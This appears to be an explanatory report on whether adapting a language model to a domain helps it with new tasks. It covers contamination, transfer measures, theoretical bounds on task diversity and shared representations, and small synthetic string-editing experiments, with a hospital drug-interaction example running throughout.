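# Does adapting a language model to a domain help it with new tasks? Fine-tuning, task diversity and shared concepts

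## What counts as a new task, and how models are adapted to a domain

Domain adaptation means further training a general-purpose language model on material from one field, such as medicine, law or finance, so that it performs better there. A language model is a large neural network that predicts text, and chat assistants are language models with extra training. Developers adapt models because specialised documents differ from ordinary web text. Guo and Yu (2022) collected evidence in *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* that models of that period were less accurate in narrow fields whose text differed greatly from their training data.

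Adaptation usually improves a model on the tasks that developers train it on. Its effect on other tasks in the same field is much less clear. Suppose a hospital trains a model to summarise discharge notes (which doctors write when patients go home) and to extract drug names from them. The model becomes good at both. A pharmacist then asks it to flag drugs in a note that interact dangerously with each other. The earlier training covered the same notes and drugs but not this task, so it is not obvious how much that training should help.

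### How a language model is built

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the network that the previous stage produced.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process for one family of models. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, most of them generated by other language models. Researchers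 call a pretrained model a base model. In an experiment, the term means the model before the training under study.

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on unlabelled text that usually comes from one domain. The hospital could train the model this way on its archive of old notes, with no questions or summaries attached. Guo and Yu list early examples, such as ClinicalBERT for clinical notes, LegalBERT for legal documents and FinBERT for financial news. When such a phase comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers call it midtraining. The word still had no standard definition in 2025, when *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposed defining it as any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, typically with more specialised data. Midtraining data can be much broader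 than a single domain. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, mixing long documents with reasoning, code, instruction following and recordings of AI agents at work.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of an input and the output the developer wants. For the hospital, a pair would be a discharge note and a clinician's summary of it. The model still predicts the next token, but training now scores it only on the output tokens, given the input, as the formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each stated as an instruction.

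In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The hospital would need a way to score the answers, such as a program that compares the interactions the model flags with a pharmacist's list. The choice between the two methods often depends on whether a task is easier to demonstrate or to grade.

Putting supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as textbooks do, is only a convention. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five separate experts by reinforcement learning, averaged them into one network, and did supervised fine-tuning last, on 330 billion tokens. The term also covers much smaller training runs, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on a few thousand annotated notes.

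### Domain and task

The standard definitions of a domain and a task come from work on classifiers. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) defines a domain as a space of possible inputs together with P(X), the probability of each input. It defines a task as a set of possible labels together with P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Switching from discharge notes to contracts changes P(X). Asking for drug interactions instead of a summary keeps the same notes but changes the correct output for each one.

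In practice, researchers use both words more loosely than this. Ramponi and Plank say that the field has no agreed definition of a domain, and ask whether Twitter is one domain or several. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred experiments, lists generalisation across tasks and across domains as separate types. It finds no precise definition of a domain, and notes that researchers have stretched "task" to cover things as small as the correct use of "any" and "ever". With modern language models, the instruction is part of the input and the output is always text, so under the formal definitions a change of task can look like a change of input.

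In this report, a domain is a body of texts and problems with a common subject and vocabulary. A task is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and a new task is one that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Deciding whether a task is meaningfully new still takes some judgement. For a model that has learned to extract drug names, extracting dosages is formally a new task, but the two are so similar that few people would be impressed if the model succeeded.

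With the two notions apart, the hospital's model can face four situations.

| | Discharge notes (the training domain) | Contracts (a new domain) |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarising (in the fine-tuning data)** | Summarise notes of patients the model has never met | Summarise a lease |
| **Finding conflicts (not in the fine-tuning data)** | Flag drugs that interact | Flag clauses that contradict each other |

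Summarising the notes of new patients is the ordinary test of machine learning, and fine-tuned models mostly pass it. Summarising a lease keeps the task fixed but shifts the distribution of inputs, which is the problem that classical domain adaptation addresses. Ramponi and Plank call this transductive transfer, and use inductive transfer for cases where the task changes. Much of the classical work tried to make a classifier of opinions about one kind of product work on another kind. Its methods are therefore of limited use for the pharmacist's question, which is a new task on the same notes. Finding the contradictory clauses changes both the domain and the task, so if the model fails, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure.

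The pharmacist's request, a new task in a familiar domain, is the case that matters most here. Intuition is also least reliable in this case, because the model's knowledge of medicine sounds like a reason to expect success.

### Three claims and a way to score them

People who work on this tend to hold some combination of three beliefs.

One view is that narrow training helps only with similar tasks. The hospital's model would then get better at extracting diagnoses, which is similar to extracting drugs, but would barely improve at spotting drug interactions.

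Another idea is that the remedy is to train on diverse tasks. If the hospital had trained the model on thirty varied tasks, such as assigning billing codes, noticing missing follow-up appointments and answering patients' questions, the model might cope with a thirty-first. Diversity here means how much of the space of possible tasks the training covers, so thirty kinds of extraction would add little diversity.

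The last belief is that text a model was trained on before fine-tuning can help it with new tasks. A model trained on pharmacology texts that describe drug interactions may be able to use that material on a task it wasn't trained to do, even if its fine-tuning was narrow. If so, the hospital might do better to add training text than to add fine-tuning tasks.

Earlier training on domain text may help with a new task through concept sharing, which means that two tasks rely on the same internal representation, so learning one can help with the other. Extracting "warfarin" from a note and flagging warfarin taken with aspirin both require the model to represent warfarin as a drug. Flagging also requires it to represent how the two drugs interact, so the overlap is partial even in a favourable case.

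A model may also store a fact without being able to use it on every task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during pretraining, a model could use the same facts on different kinds of question. It became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but at verifying statements only in a much later long-context stage. Among facts the model could already retrieve in some other form, 72.3% became usable for multiple choice by the expected time, compared with 31.9% for sentence completion. Clinical tasks require more than recalling simple facts in simple formats, so it seems unwise to assume that whatever a model has learned in one form will be available in another.

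Testing any of this requires a number. Transfer is the change in performance on one task that training on another task causes, and when performance falls researchers speak of negative transfer. To measure it they keep a task out of training on purpose, a held-out task, and test the model on it before and after. A raw change in points is hard to compare across tasks, since some have more room for improvement than others. A more useful quantity is the share of the possible gain that transferred:

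> share transferred = (score after training on other tasks − score before) ÷ (score after training on the target task − score before)

Suppose the base model scores 40 on flagging interactions, and 46 after the hospital fine-tunes it on summaries and drug names. A second copy of the base model, fine-tuned directly on interactions, scores 70. The share is (46 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.2, so fine-tuning on summaries and drug names gave a fifth of the improvement that direct training gave.

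A share of 0 means no transfer, a negative share means that training made the model worse at the target task, and a share above 1 is possible if training on the other tasks helps more than training on the target task's own data. The share depends on how much target data the comparison copy received, and it becomes unstable when direct training gains little. Theorists have derived bounds on related quantities, and experimenters have measured transfer between many pairs of tasks. Both kinds of work need a trustworthy "score before", which is harder to get than it seems.

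### What the base model has already seen

A task absent from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in pretraining. Pretraining text contains medical forums, pharmacy exams and drug leaflets, and may include thousands of worked questions about drug interactions. If so, the hospital's fine-tuning might have taught the model nothing about the task and only made its existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

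*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) distinguishes task contamination, where the training text included other examples of the same task, from the better-known test-data contamination, where it included the test questions themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained on 3 school mathematics problems of a certain style with one trained on 10,000. The first model may need to reason to solve the next problem of that style, while the second can solve it by habit.

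The effect on scores can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For the same amount of computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each task, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both. Older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because newer ones had already trained for these tasks.

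A further test in the same paper suggests that the newer models had practised the form of the task, and makes it unlikely that they had memorised the questions. On two other benchmarks, newer models did no better than older ones in the original format, where the evaluation compares the likelihood of each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the newer models did better.

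Hidden exposure in pretraining affects the result of the transfer formula. If a second hospital's base model had seen many interaction questions in pretraining, it might start at 64, reach 67 after training on summaries and drug names, and reach 70 after direct training. The share transferred would be 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The second hospital would report much better transfer than the first, even though its actual gain was half as large. Hidden exposure can even turn a gain into a loss. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately placed copies of a mathematics test in pretraining text. Later supervised fine-tuning raised the test score when contamination was low and lowered it when contamination was high.

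For most models, only the developer can search the pretraining data to check whether a task is new. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies disclose less about their training data than about almost anything else, and that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 within a year. Developers of models with downloadable weights don't disclose much more. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for pretraining. The 27 that offered weights but little else met about 5 criteria on average, while the 14 that also released substantial code and data met about 16. None fully documented the overlap between training data and evaluations.

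Even when a model's training data is fully open, it is hard to confirm that a task is new to the model. An early study of held-out tasks, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), searched its pretraining corpus for long strings from its test inputs and found matches for 9.12% of one benchmark. But a string search finds only copied text and misses the same task in different words. Li and Flanigan point out that even differences in formatting can hide examples, so finding no matches is weak evidence that a task is new. The K2 Team removed near-copies of the benchmarks it reports on from its data, but acknowledges that its filter cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

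Developers now often put tasks in the pretraining data deliberately. The *K2-Horizon* pretraining corpus includes 32.2 million documents made from fine-tuning conversations, and more than a billion synthetic texts in genres and reasoning styles that the team chose, such as legal memoranda. It also includes PubMed, the archive of biomedical papers. Such a base model has been trained on examples of instruction following and a good deal of medical text before any hospital adapts it, so it isn't accurate to call it "untrained" on a clinical task.

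Before-and-after comparisons are still informative despite this. If a model's score on a properly held-out task rises from 40 to 46 after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning had an effect. But the scores don't show whether the model learned the task or only became readier to use abilities it already had, and these explanations predict different results on a task that really is new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice on the task before comparing them. This works well for ranking models, but it can't settle which explanation is right, because the task is no longer new after the practice.

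Some researchers invent their material instead. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models dispatch trading ships under a fictional charter, so that no model could know the rules from pretraining. However, any large base model already has the general skills of comparing prices and checking a list of conditions.

Stricter control requires building the pretraining corpus too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a synthetic world of 8 domains and 12 tasks, with text in two variants. The experimenters varied the first variant's share of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model towards the second variant across all domains and tasks. They then retrained it on a single combination of domain and task and measured how far the effect spread to the rest, relative to the effect on the trained combination. This measure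 is closely related to the transfer share. On a hard task it rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the first variant's share of pretraining grew from 32.5% to 100%, while on an easy task it barely changed. At least in that small world, how far the effects of fine-tuning spread depends partly on the base model. Repeating the experiment in natural language would mean pretraining large models many times over, at a cost the paper calls prohibitive.

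## What theory says about learning a new task

Learning theorists study questions like the pharmacist's by proving bounds, which are limits that a model's error stays below as long as certain assumptions hold. The learners in these proofs are far simpler than a commercial language model, so the bounds shouldn't be used to estimate a hospital's error rate. They are useful mainly for distinguishing the factors that make a new task easy or hard.

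### When only the texts change

The standard bound for domain adaptation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers a classifier that answers yes or no. A developer trains the classifier on labelled examples from a source domain and then uses it on a target domain:

> target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

(The full version adds a small term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample.)

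The divergence measures how well classifiers of the type in use can distinguish the two collections of inputs. Researchers can measure it without labels by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type could reach.

The proof compares the trained classifier with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target domain, the trained classifier can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, their disagreement rate on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error is therefore at most the trained classifier's source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s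 errors on the two domains.

In one of the paper's examples, a spam filter learns from many users' email and then has to serve a new user. People mostly agree about what counts as spam, so one filter could serve everyone fairly well and λ is small. That leaves the difference between the users' email, which a developer can measure, and perhaps reduce, without new labels.

The task can also change while the texts stay the same. Suppose the hospital trains a classifier to detect whether a note mentions warfarin, but the pharmacist wants to know whether the note contains a dangerous interaction. Both questions concern the same notes, so the divergence is already 0 and making the texts more alike can't help. If 30% of notes mention warfarin, 10% contain a dangerous interaction and 5% do both, the correct answers differ on the 25% with only warfarin and the 5% with only an interaction. A classifier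 that gives one answer per note must get one of the two questions wrong on each of these notes, so λ is at least 0.30. A perfect warfarin detector would be wrong about interactions 30% of the time, while a classifier that always answered "no" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

For a language model, the question is part of the input, so one model can answer both questions and λ may be close to 0. But every training input contains the warfarin question and every target input contains the other question, so a classifier can tell the two sets apart perfectly. Half the divergence can then reach its maximum of 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, so reducing λ this way does not tighten the bound.

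Labelled examples from the target do help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that gives weight α to target examples and 1 − α to source examples. This weighting multiplies the penalty for using the source (half the divergence plus λ) by 1 − α, so it removes the penalty completely only when α is 1 and training ignores the old tasks.

### Tasks that share a representation

To get further, theorists have to assume that the tasks have something in common. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, assume that every task has the form f(h(x)), where x is the note, h is a shared representation, and f is a function specific to one task. The representation might turn a note into a few numbers that record which drugs it lists, what the diagnosis is and whether any drugs interact. The function f turns those numbers into an answer. Requiring every task to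 use the same h is a strict form of concept sharing.

Their learner works in two stages. It first trains on t tasks, with n labelled examples of each, and finds the representation and the t task functions that fit best together. It then freezes the representation and learns only the new task's function, from m labelled examples of the new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error above the best possible is at most

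> (1/ν) × √((C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)) + √(C(F) / m)

C(H) is the complexity of the representation, roughly the number of quantities the learner has to estimate, and C(F) is the same measure for a single task function. The number ν measures task diversity.

The first term comes from learning the representation, which uses all n × t training examples. The second comes from learning the new task once the representation is in place, which uses the m new examples. A learner that ignored the old tasks would have to learn both from those m examples. If a note has 10,000 measurable features and the representation reduces them to 3, the learner has to estimate only 3 quantities from the new examples instead of about 10,000.

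The bound also improves with more examples of each training task. According to Tripuraneni and colleagues, the leading term in earlier general bounds shrank only as the number of tasks grew, however many examples each one had. Those bounds fitted practice badly, because developers often have a lot of data for a few tasks. The improvement assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution and that the training tasks are diverse. The first assumption fits the pharmacist, who works with the same notes as everyone else.

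Diversity has an exact definition here. Take any faulty representation the learner might end up with, and let it choose the best possible task function on top of that representation for each task. Two quantities then matter. One is the extra error that the fault causes on average across the training tasks. The other is the extra error it causes on the worst new task under consideration. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every possible faulty representation,

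> extra error on the worst new task ≤ (average extra error on the training tasks) / ν + ε

When ν is large, any fault that would hurt a new task also shows up in training, where the learner can correct it, but when ν is tiny, a serious fault can go almost unnoticed. The definition depends on which new tasks are considered, so the same training set can be diverse for one set of new tasks but not for another.

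### Three concepts

In the linear case, each task's answer depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Suppose there are three numbers, for drugs, diagnoses and interactions, so that a task is a list of three weights. Averaging the products of these weights over the training tasks gives a 3 × 3 matrix, the task covariance. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the tasks cover each independent direction, and ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue.

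If each task uses exactly one concept, with weight 1, each eigenvalue is the share of tasks that use the corresponding concept. Here are three ways the hospital could choose 100 training tasks.

| Tasks on drugs, diagnoses, interactions | Eigenvalues | Inverse of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | infinite (no guarantee) |
| 50, 49, 1 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 100 |
| As even as possible | about 0.33 each | about 3 |

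In the first row, a learner could fit every training task perfectly even if the third number in its representation were wrong, so training would not reveal the error. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a new task about interactions. The learner would still do well on a new task that mixes drugs and diagnoses, because the training tasks are diverse with respect to those concepts. This is roughly the belief that narrow training helps only with similar tasks, if "similar" means "built from the same concepts".

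The second row has a guarantee, but it is weak because the first term of the bound is about 33 times as large as with even coverage. That term falls with the square root of the number of examples, so making up the difference would take about 1,100 times as many examples of each training task. Adding a few tasks about interactions would take much less data. Three tasks, one for each concept, give eigenvalues of 0.33, so by this measure they are more diverse than the 100 tasks in either of the first two rows.

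If task functions are linear, three well-chosen tasks are enough to cover three concepts. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) shows that without this assumption, the number of training tasks needed for diversity can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the representation. This can happen even when each task function is a very simple neural network that outputs zero until a weighted sum passes a threshold. If the number of tasks doubled with each dimension, for example, a 30-dimensional representation would need more than a billion.

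The paper's construction is a worst case. Each task responds only to inputs in one small region of the representation, as if every task concerned patients with one specific combination of age, dose and kidney function. A training set then gives no information about regions its tasks don't cover. Clinical tasks are probably not this isolated, though drug interactions often depend on thresholds and combinations. The paper also has a more encouraging result. If the training tasks are diverse for simple functions, that diversity carries over to new tasks that put a more complicated function on top of the same representation. Simple training tasks may therefore prepare a model better for complicated tasks than complicated training tasks do for simple ones.

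### New combinations of known steps

Many new tasks are rearrangements of familiar steps, and theory gives much more reason to expect success on these. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study tasks that consist of T steps, with D possible operations at each step, which makes D^T possible tasks. They prove that a learner can handle all of them after training on about D × ln(100 × D × T) tasks picked at random.

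Suppose a clinical task has four steps: choose a section of the note, extract something from it, compare that with something else, and report the result. With ten options at each step, there are 10,000 possible tasks. The formula gives 10 × ln(4,000), or about 83 training tasks.

This is because the learner only needs to meet each option at each step at least once, not every combination of options. With D options at each of T steps, there are D × T to meet, and a random task misses any particular one with probability 1 − 1/D. After D × ln(100 × D × T) random tasks, the chance that any option is still missing is at most 1%.

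This result assumes that each step has a finite number of options and that different options produce detectably different outputs. The training examples must also show the result of every step, not only the final answer. Without the intermediate results, the whole task becomes a single step with 10,000 options, and the formula gives about 138,000 random draws, which in effect means training on the entire family. The theorem also assumes unlimited examples of each training task and some worked examples of the new one. In the clinical case, the learner needs about 84 of these worked examples if the output distributions for any two options differ by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

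Whether the training tasks are chosen at random also matters. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained small models to use examples to find three secret positions in a ten-bit string, and to compute step by step whether those positions held an odd number of ones. When training left out every task that contained both positions 4 and 6, accuracy on the missing tasks was 96.2%. When it left out every task whose second secret position was 5, accuracy was 45.6%, about what guessing would give, even though the models had seen 5 as the first or third secret position.

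For the pharmacist, a great deal depends on whether the hospital's training tasks included the step "compare each drug with every other drug". If they did, perhaps in a task that looks for duplicate prescriptions, flagging interactions may be a new combination of known steps. If the training tasks only involved extracting and summarising, the missing step poses the same problem as the missing third concept. Real tasks don't come with a list of their steps, so it may be hard to know in advance which case applies.

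Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a geometric argument in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each prompt in their study contains pairs of inputs and numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the number for the next input. The training rules come from a few separate subspaces. In terms of the three concepts, some training prompts might use only drugs and others only diagnoses, but no prompt would use both.

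The trained model can follow a rule that mixes drugs and diagnoses, even though such a rule had zero probability in training. With long enough prompts, its error falls to the level of the noise. In general, it succeeds on any weighted combination of the training rules, a set called their span. Outside the span, its error grows with sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the new rules and the span. At 90 degrees the model does no better than always guessing zero, and at 30 degrees its error is a quarter of the way from perfect to that level.

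The last result holds even with unlimited examples in the prompt, from which ordinary regression would recover any linear rule. The model's weights are fixed after training and discard the directions that the training rules never used. No prompt can restore those directions, but further training on the new task could. This is a good reason not to treat examples in a prompt and examples for fine-tuning as interchangeable.

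Kwon and colleagues also find that diversity can speed up training. When two groups of tasks share some directions but not all, the model learns the shared directions first, then quickly learns the rest. In their approximation, this shortens the slowest phase of training by at most about 17%, and has no effect if the groups share all or none of their directions. This part of the analysis relies on an assumption about how training proceeds. All the theorems concern one-layer models with a simplified attention mechanism, trained on linear regression with random inputs. Small standard transformers behaved similarly in experiments, but both settings are very different from clinical language.

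### What unlabelled text can supply

The shared representation doesn't have to come from labelled tasks, as it has so far in this section. Xu and Tewari show that, under some technical conditions, one task with many possible outputs can be as diverse as many separate tasks. Pretraining is formally one task, predicting the next token, with tens of thousands of possible outputs. Nobody has shown that pretraining meets their conditions, but the result makes it less surprising that a single training objective could produce a broadly useful representation.

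Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, treat the matter directly. In their model, a hidden representation z lies behind both the text and the correct label, and once z is known, the text holds no further information about the label. The learner first fits a model of the unlabelled text, which gives it an estimate of how text relates to z. It then holds that estimate fixed and uses labelled examples only to learn how z relates to the answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error above the best possible is at most

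> √(complexity of the representation / number of unlabelled texts) + √(complexity of the task / number of labelled examples)

Without pretraining, a model would have to learn both the hidden factors behind the data and their relation to the answer from the labelled examples alone. In one of the paper's worked cases, a few hidden factors generate many observed features, and the answer is a weighted sum of the factors. With 1,000 features, 10 factors, a million unlabelled texts and 1,000 labelled examples, ordinary regression has an error of the order of 1,000/1,000, or 1. Pretraining reduces the error to the order of 1,000/1,000,000 + 10/1,000, or about 0.011.

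In the three-concept example, this would help the hospital whose 100 tasks never involved interactions. If the model had already learned all three concepts from unlabelled text, the gap in the training tasks would matter much less, and the pharmacist would need only enough labelled examples to find three weights. This is the theoretical case for believing that earlier training on text can help a model with new tasks.

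This works under a condition that Ge and colleagues call informativeness. It must be possible to infer from the distribution of the text how text relates to the hidden representation, at least up to changes that make no difference to the task. They prove that without some such condition unlabelled data can be useless. For example, the hospital might use a private formula to assign each patient a priority code after the doctors have written their notes. The notes would be the same whatever the formula was, so even an infinite archive of them would contain no information about it.

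Between these extremes, a concept may appear only weakly in the text. In the factor example, part of the bound grows with the inverse fourth power of the weakest factor's strength in the text, so a factor a tenth as strong could need up to 10,000 times as much text for the same guarantee. Coverage therefore matters for text as it does for tasks, and a large archive can't replace one in which the relevant concept appears clearly.

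The theorem also assumes that the unlabelled texts come from the same distribution as the task's inputs. The hospital's archive of old notes meets this assumption, but it may contain little about dangerous drug interactions, since doctors try not to prescribe those combinations. A pharmacology textbook explains interactions at length and is the more plausible source of the missing concept, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it doesn't read like a discharge note.

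### Finding the right task from a prompt

Even with a good representation, a model still has to work out which task someone wants done. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose how a model might do this from examples in a prompt. They suppose that every pretraining document follows some hidden concept, such as a short biography's usual order of name, nationality and occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer that concept. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the model uses the same ability to arrive at "Polish".

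A concept in this sense is a whole pattern of text, so it is closer to a task than to a single idea such as warfarin. The model's answer is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

> p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose a model has learned two patterns, listing drugs and flagging their interactions, and initially gives the listing pattern a 99% probability for a clinical prompt. Each example in the prompt is five times as probable under the interaction pattern. After three examples, the odds are 125 to 99 in favor of the interaction pattern, so its probability is 56%. After five, it is 97%. But if pretraining had never included the interaction pattern, its starting probability would be 0, and no number of examples could raise it.

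Xie and colleagues prove that, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the model's predictions become the best possible as the number of examples grows. The jumps between examples in a prompt, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", don't occur in real biographies, and each one is misleading evidence about the concept. Each example has to provide enough information about the concept to outweigh that evidence, and longer examples do this better.

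The proof assumes that the text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on a hidden state and each state depends only on the one before. It also assumes that the language model has matched the pretraining distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the pretraining text. In experiments with small models, in-context learning failed when the prompts were based on other concepts. The theory therefore explains how a model could perform a task absent from fine-tuning, but not one absent from pretraining too.

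*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later analysis that avoids these restrictive assumptions and splits the error into one part from learning what tasks have in common and another from learning the task at hand. For a model that has to choose among N known components, the error from the prompt is at most log(N) divided by the prompt's length. Going from a thousand components to a million therefore only doubles the prompt length needed for the same guarantee. On this account, a model can find a known task among many with a fairly short prompt.

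How the model comes to know the tasks is less clear. Another survey, *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), lists how a model obtains latent concepts from its pretraining text as an open challenge. It also notes that definitions of a latent concept vary, and that almost any hidden information that helps with the task could count as one. The theory is therefore hard to test in advance, though it is easy to apply to results that are already known.

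### How much of this applies to real models

Most of these results don't cover the pharmacist's case, in which the model gets an instruction and no examples. The last term in the bounds of Tripuraneni and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues becomes infinite without labelled examples of the new task, and the compositional theorem also needs demonstrations. The theory of latent concepts comes closest, because an instruction, like an example, can be evidence about the task. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats prompts in general as evoking concepts that the model learned in pretraining. But Xie's group proved their guarantee for a growing number of examples.

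The theory mostly predicts how quickly a model will learn a new task, not how well it will do on the first attempt. The hospital could test this by fine-tuning both the base model and its adapted model on the same 50 labelled notes about interactions and comparing the results. If the adapted model scored no higher at first but learned faster, the earlier training would have helped in the way the theorems describe, and a test without examples would miss that benefit.

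The bounds are also mostly upper bounds on error under the theory's assumptions, so a weak guarantee doesn't mean that a model will do badly. One of the theorems on shared representations has an explicit constant of 4,096, which shows that the formulas are far too loose to predict a score. In the three-concept example, the smallest eigenvalue of 0 means only that good results on the training tasks don't guarantee good results on interactions. A base model trained on a lot of pharmacology text may handle them anyway.

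The impossibility results are narrow and do not show that a large language model must fail on a new clinical task. The exponential lower bound concerns the worst case within a family of functions, and the failure outside the span holds exactly for one simplified architecture.

It is also very hard to check whether such a model meets the assumptions. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts it represents, so nobody can compute the task covariance for a real fine-tuning set. A developer can see that one set of tasks looks more varied than another, but cannot reliably estimate ν for either.

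The learners in these proofs freeze the representation before they turn to the new task, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network, including the parts that pretraining built. Tripuraneni and colleagues name this gap as a direction for future work. Suppose the hospital's base model had learned about drug interactions from pretraining text. Fine-tuning on summaries and drug names might leave that knowledge intact, make it easier to use, or damage it, and we can't predict which from a theory in which the representation stays fixed.

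## Small models trained from scratch on invented tasks

An experiment can update all of a network's weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and measure how performance changes on tasks outside the training data. The result is hard to interpret with a large commercial model, because the pretraining data may have included those tasks without the experimenter knowing. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) raises the same problem for tasks that combine familiar steps in a new order.

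Some researchers avoid the problem by inventing a small world, such as a set of rules for editing strings or a map with made-up cities. They write all of a small model's training data themselves, so they know exactly what it has been trained on. Small models also need little compute, so researchers can train hundreds of them and change one factor at a time, including the pretraining data.

### How many rules a model needs before it can follow a new one

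An early experiment of this kind, in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), used a very simple instruction. The model was given a string and a rule for replacing one sequence of letters with another, and was trained to produce the edited string. In an example from the same researchers' *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), the rule iss → art turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because it applies only to the first match, and leaves "canada" unchanged. Each rule counts as a task, so a rule absent from training is a new task, at least formally.

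The model was a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with six layers and roughly 5 million parameters. The researchers always trained it on 1 million examples but varied how many rules those examples covered. With 100 rules, each rule had 10,000 examples, and with 100,000 rules, each had 10. They then tested the model on 100,000 examples whose rules were not in the training data.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of every training rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change was abrupt and came at about 400 rules, though the researchers mention 500 elsewhere, so the threshold is approximate. With a fixed amount of data, using more rules helped far more than using more examples of each rule.

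In a second version, some strings contained no match and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged. If half of the test strings had no match, such a model would score 50% even if it couldn't follow any new rules. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring strings with a match separately from those without one.

When a few rules made up most of the training examples, accuracy fell steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules, but hardly at all for those trained on 10,000 or more. The researchers think very rare rules contribute little to training, so 1,000 unevenly represented rules can amount to fewer than 500 useful ones. A hospital may have the same problem if it lists thirty fine-tuning tasks but takes nearly all its examples from two of them.

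The models needed varied rules as well as a large number of them. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* restricted the rules to three families of regular patterns: runs of each letter (aaabbbccc), a short pattern repeated (abcabc), and a short pattern alternating with its mirror image (abccbaabc). Models trained on a single family could follow new rules from that family but scored zero on less regular ones. Combining runs with repeated patterns didn't help. Models trained on all three families could follow much less regular rules, including rules with no pattern at all. Even with all three families, models failed completely with 500 rules but had high accuracy with 5,000.

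It isn't clear why the third family made such a difference. Perhaps a model can learn two separate shortcuts, but the general procedure is easier to learn than three. The result supports the distinction between the number of tasks and their diversity, because adding more rules of the same kind didn't help with rules of other kinds.

The training strings also affected accuracy. The researchers varied how often the letters to replace occurred in each training string, then tested new rules on strings with 1 to 20 matches. The table gives the share of correct answers.

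| Matches in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Always 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Always 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| A mix from 1 to 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

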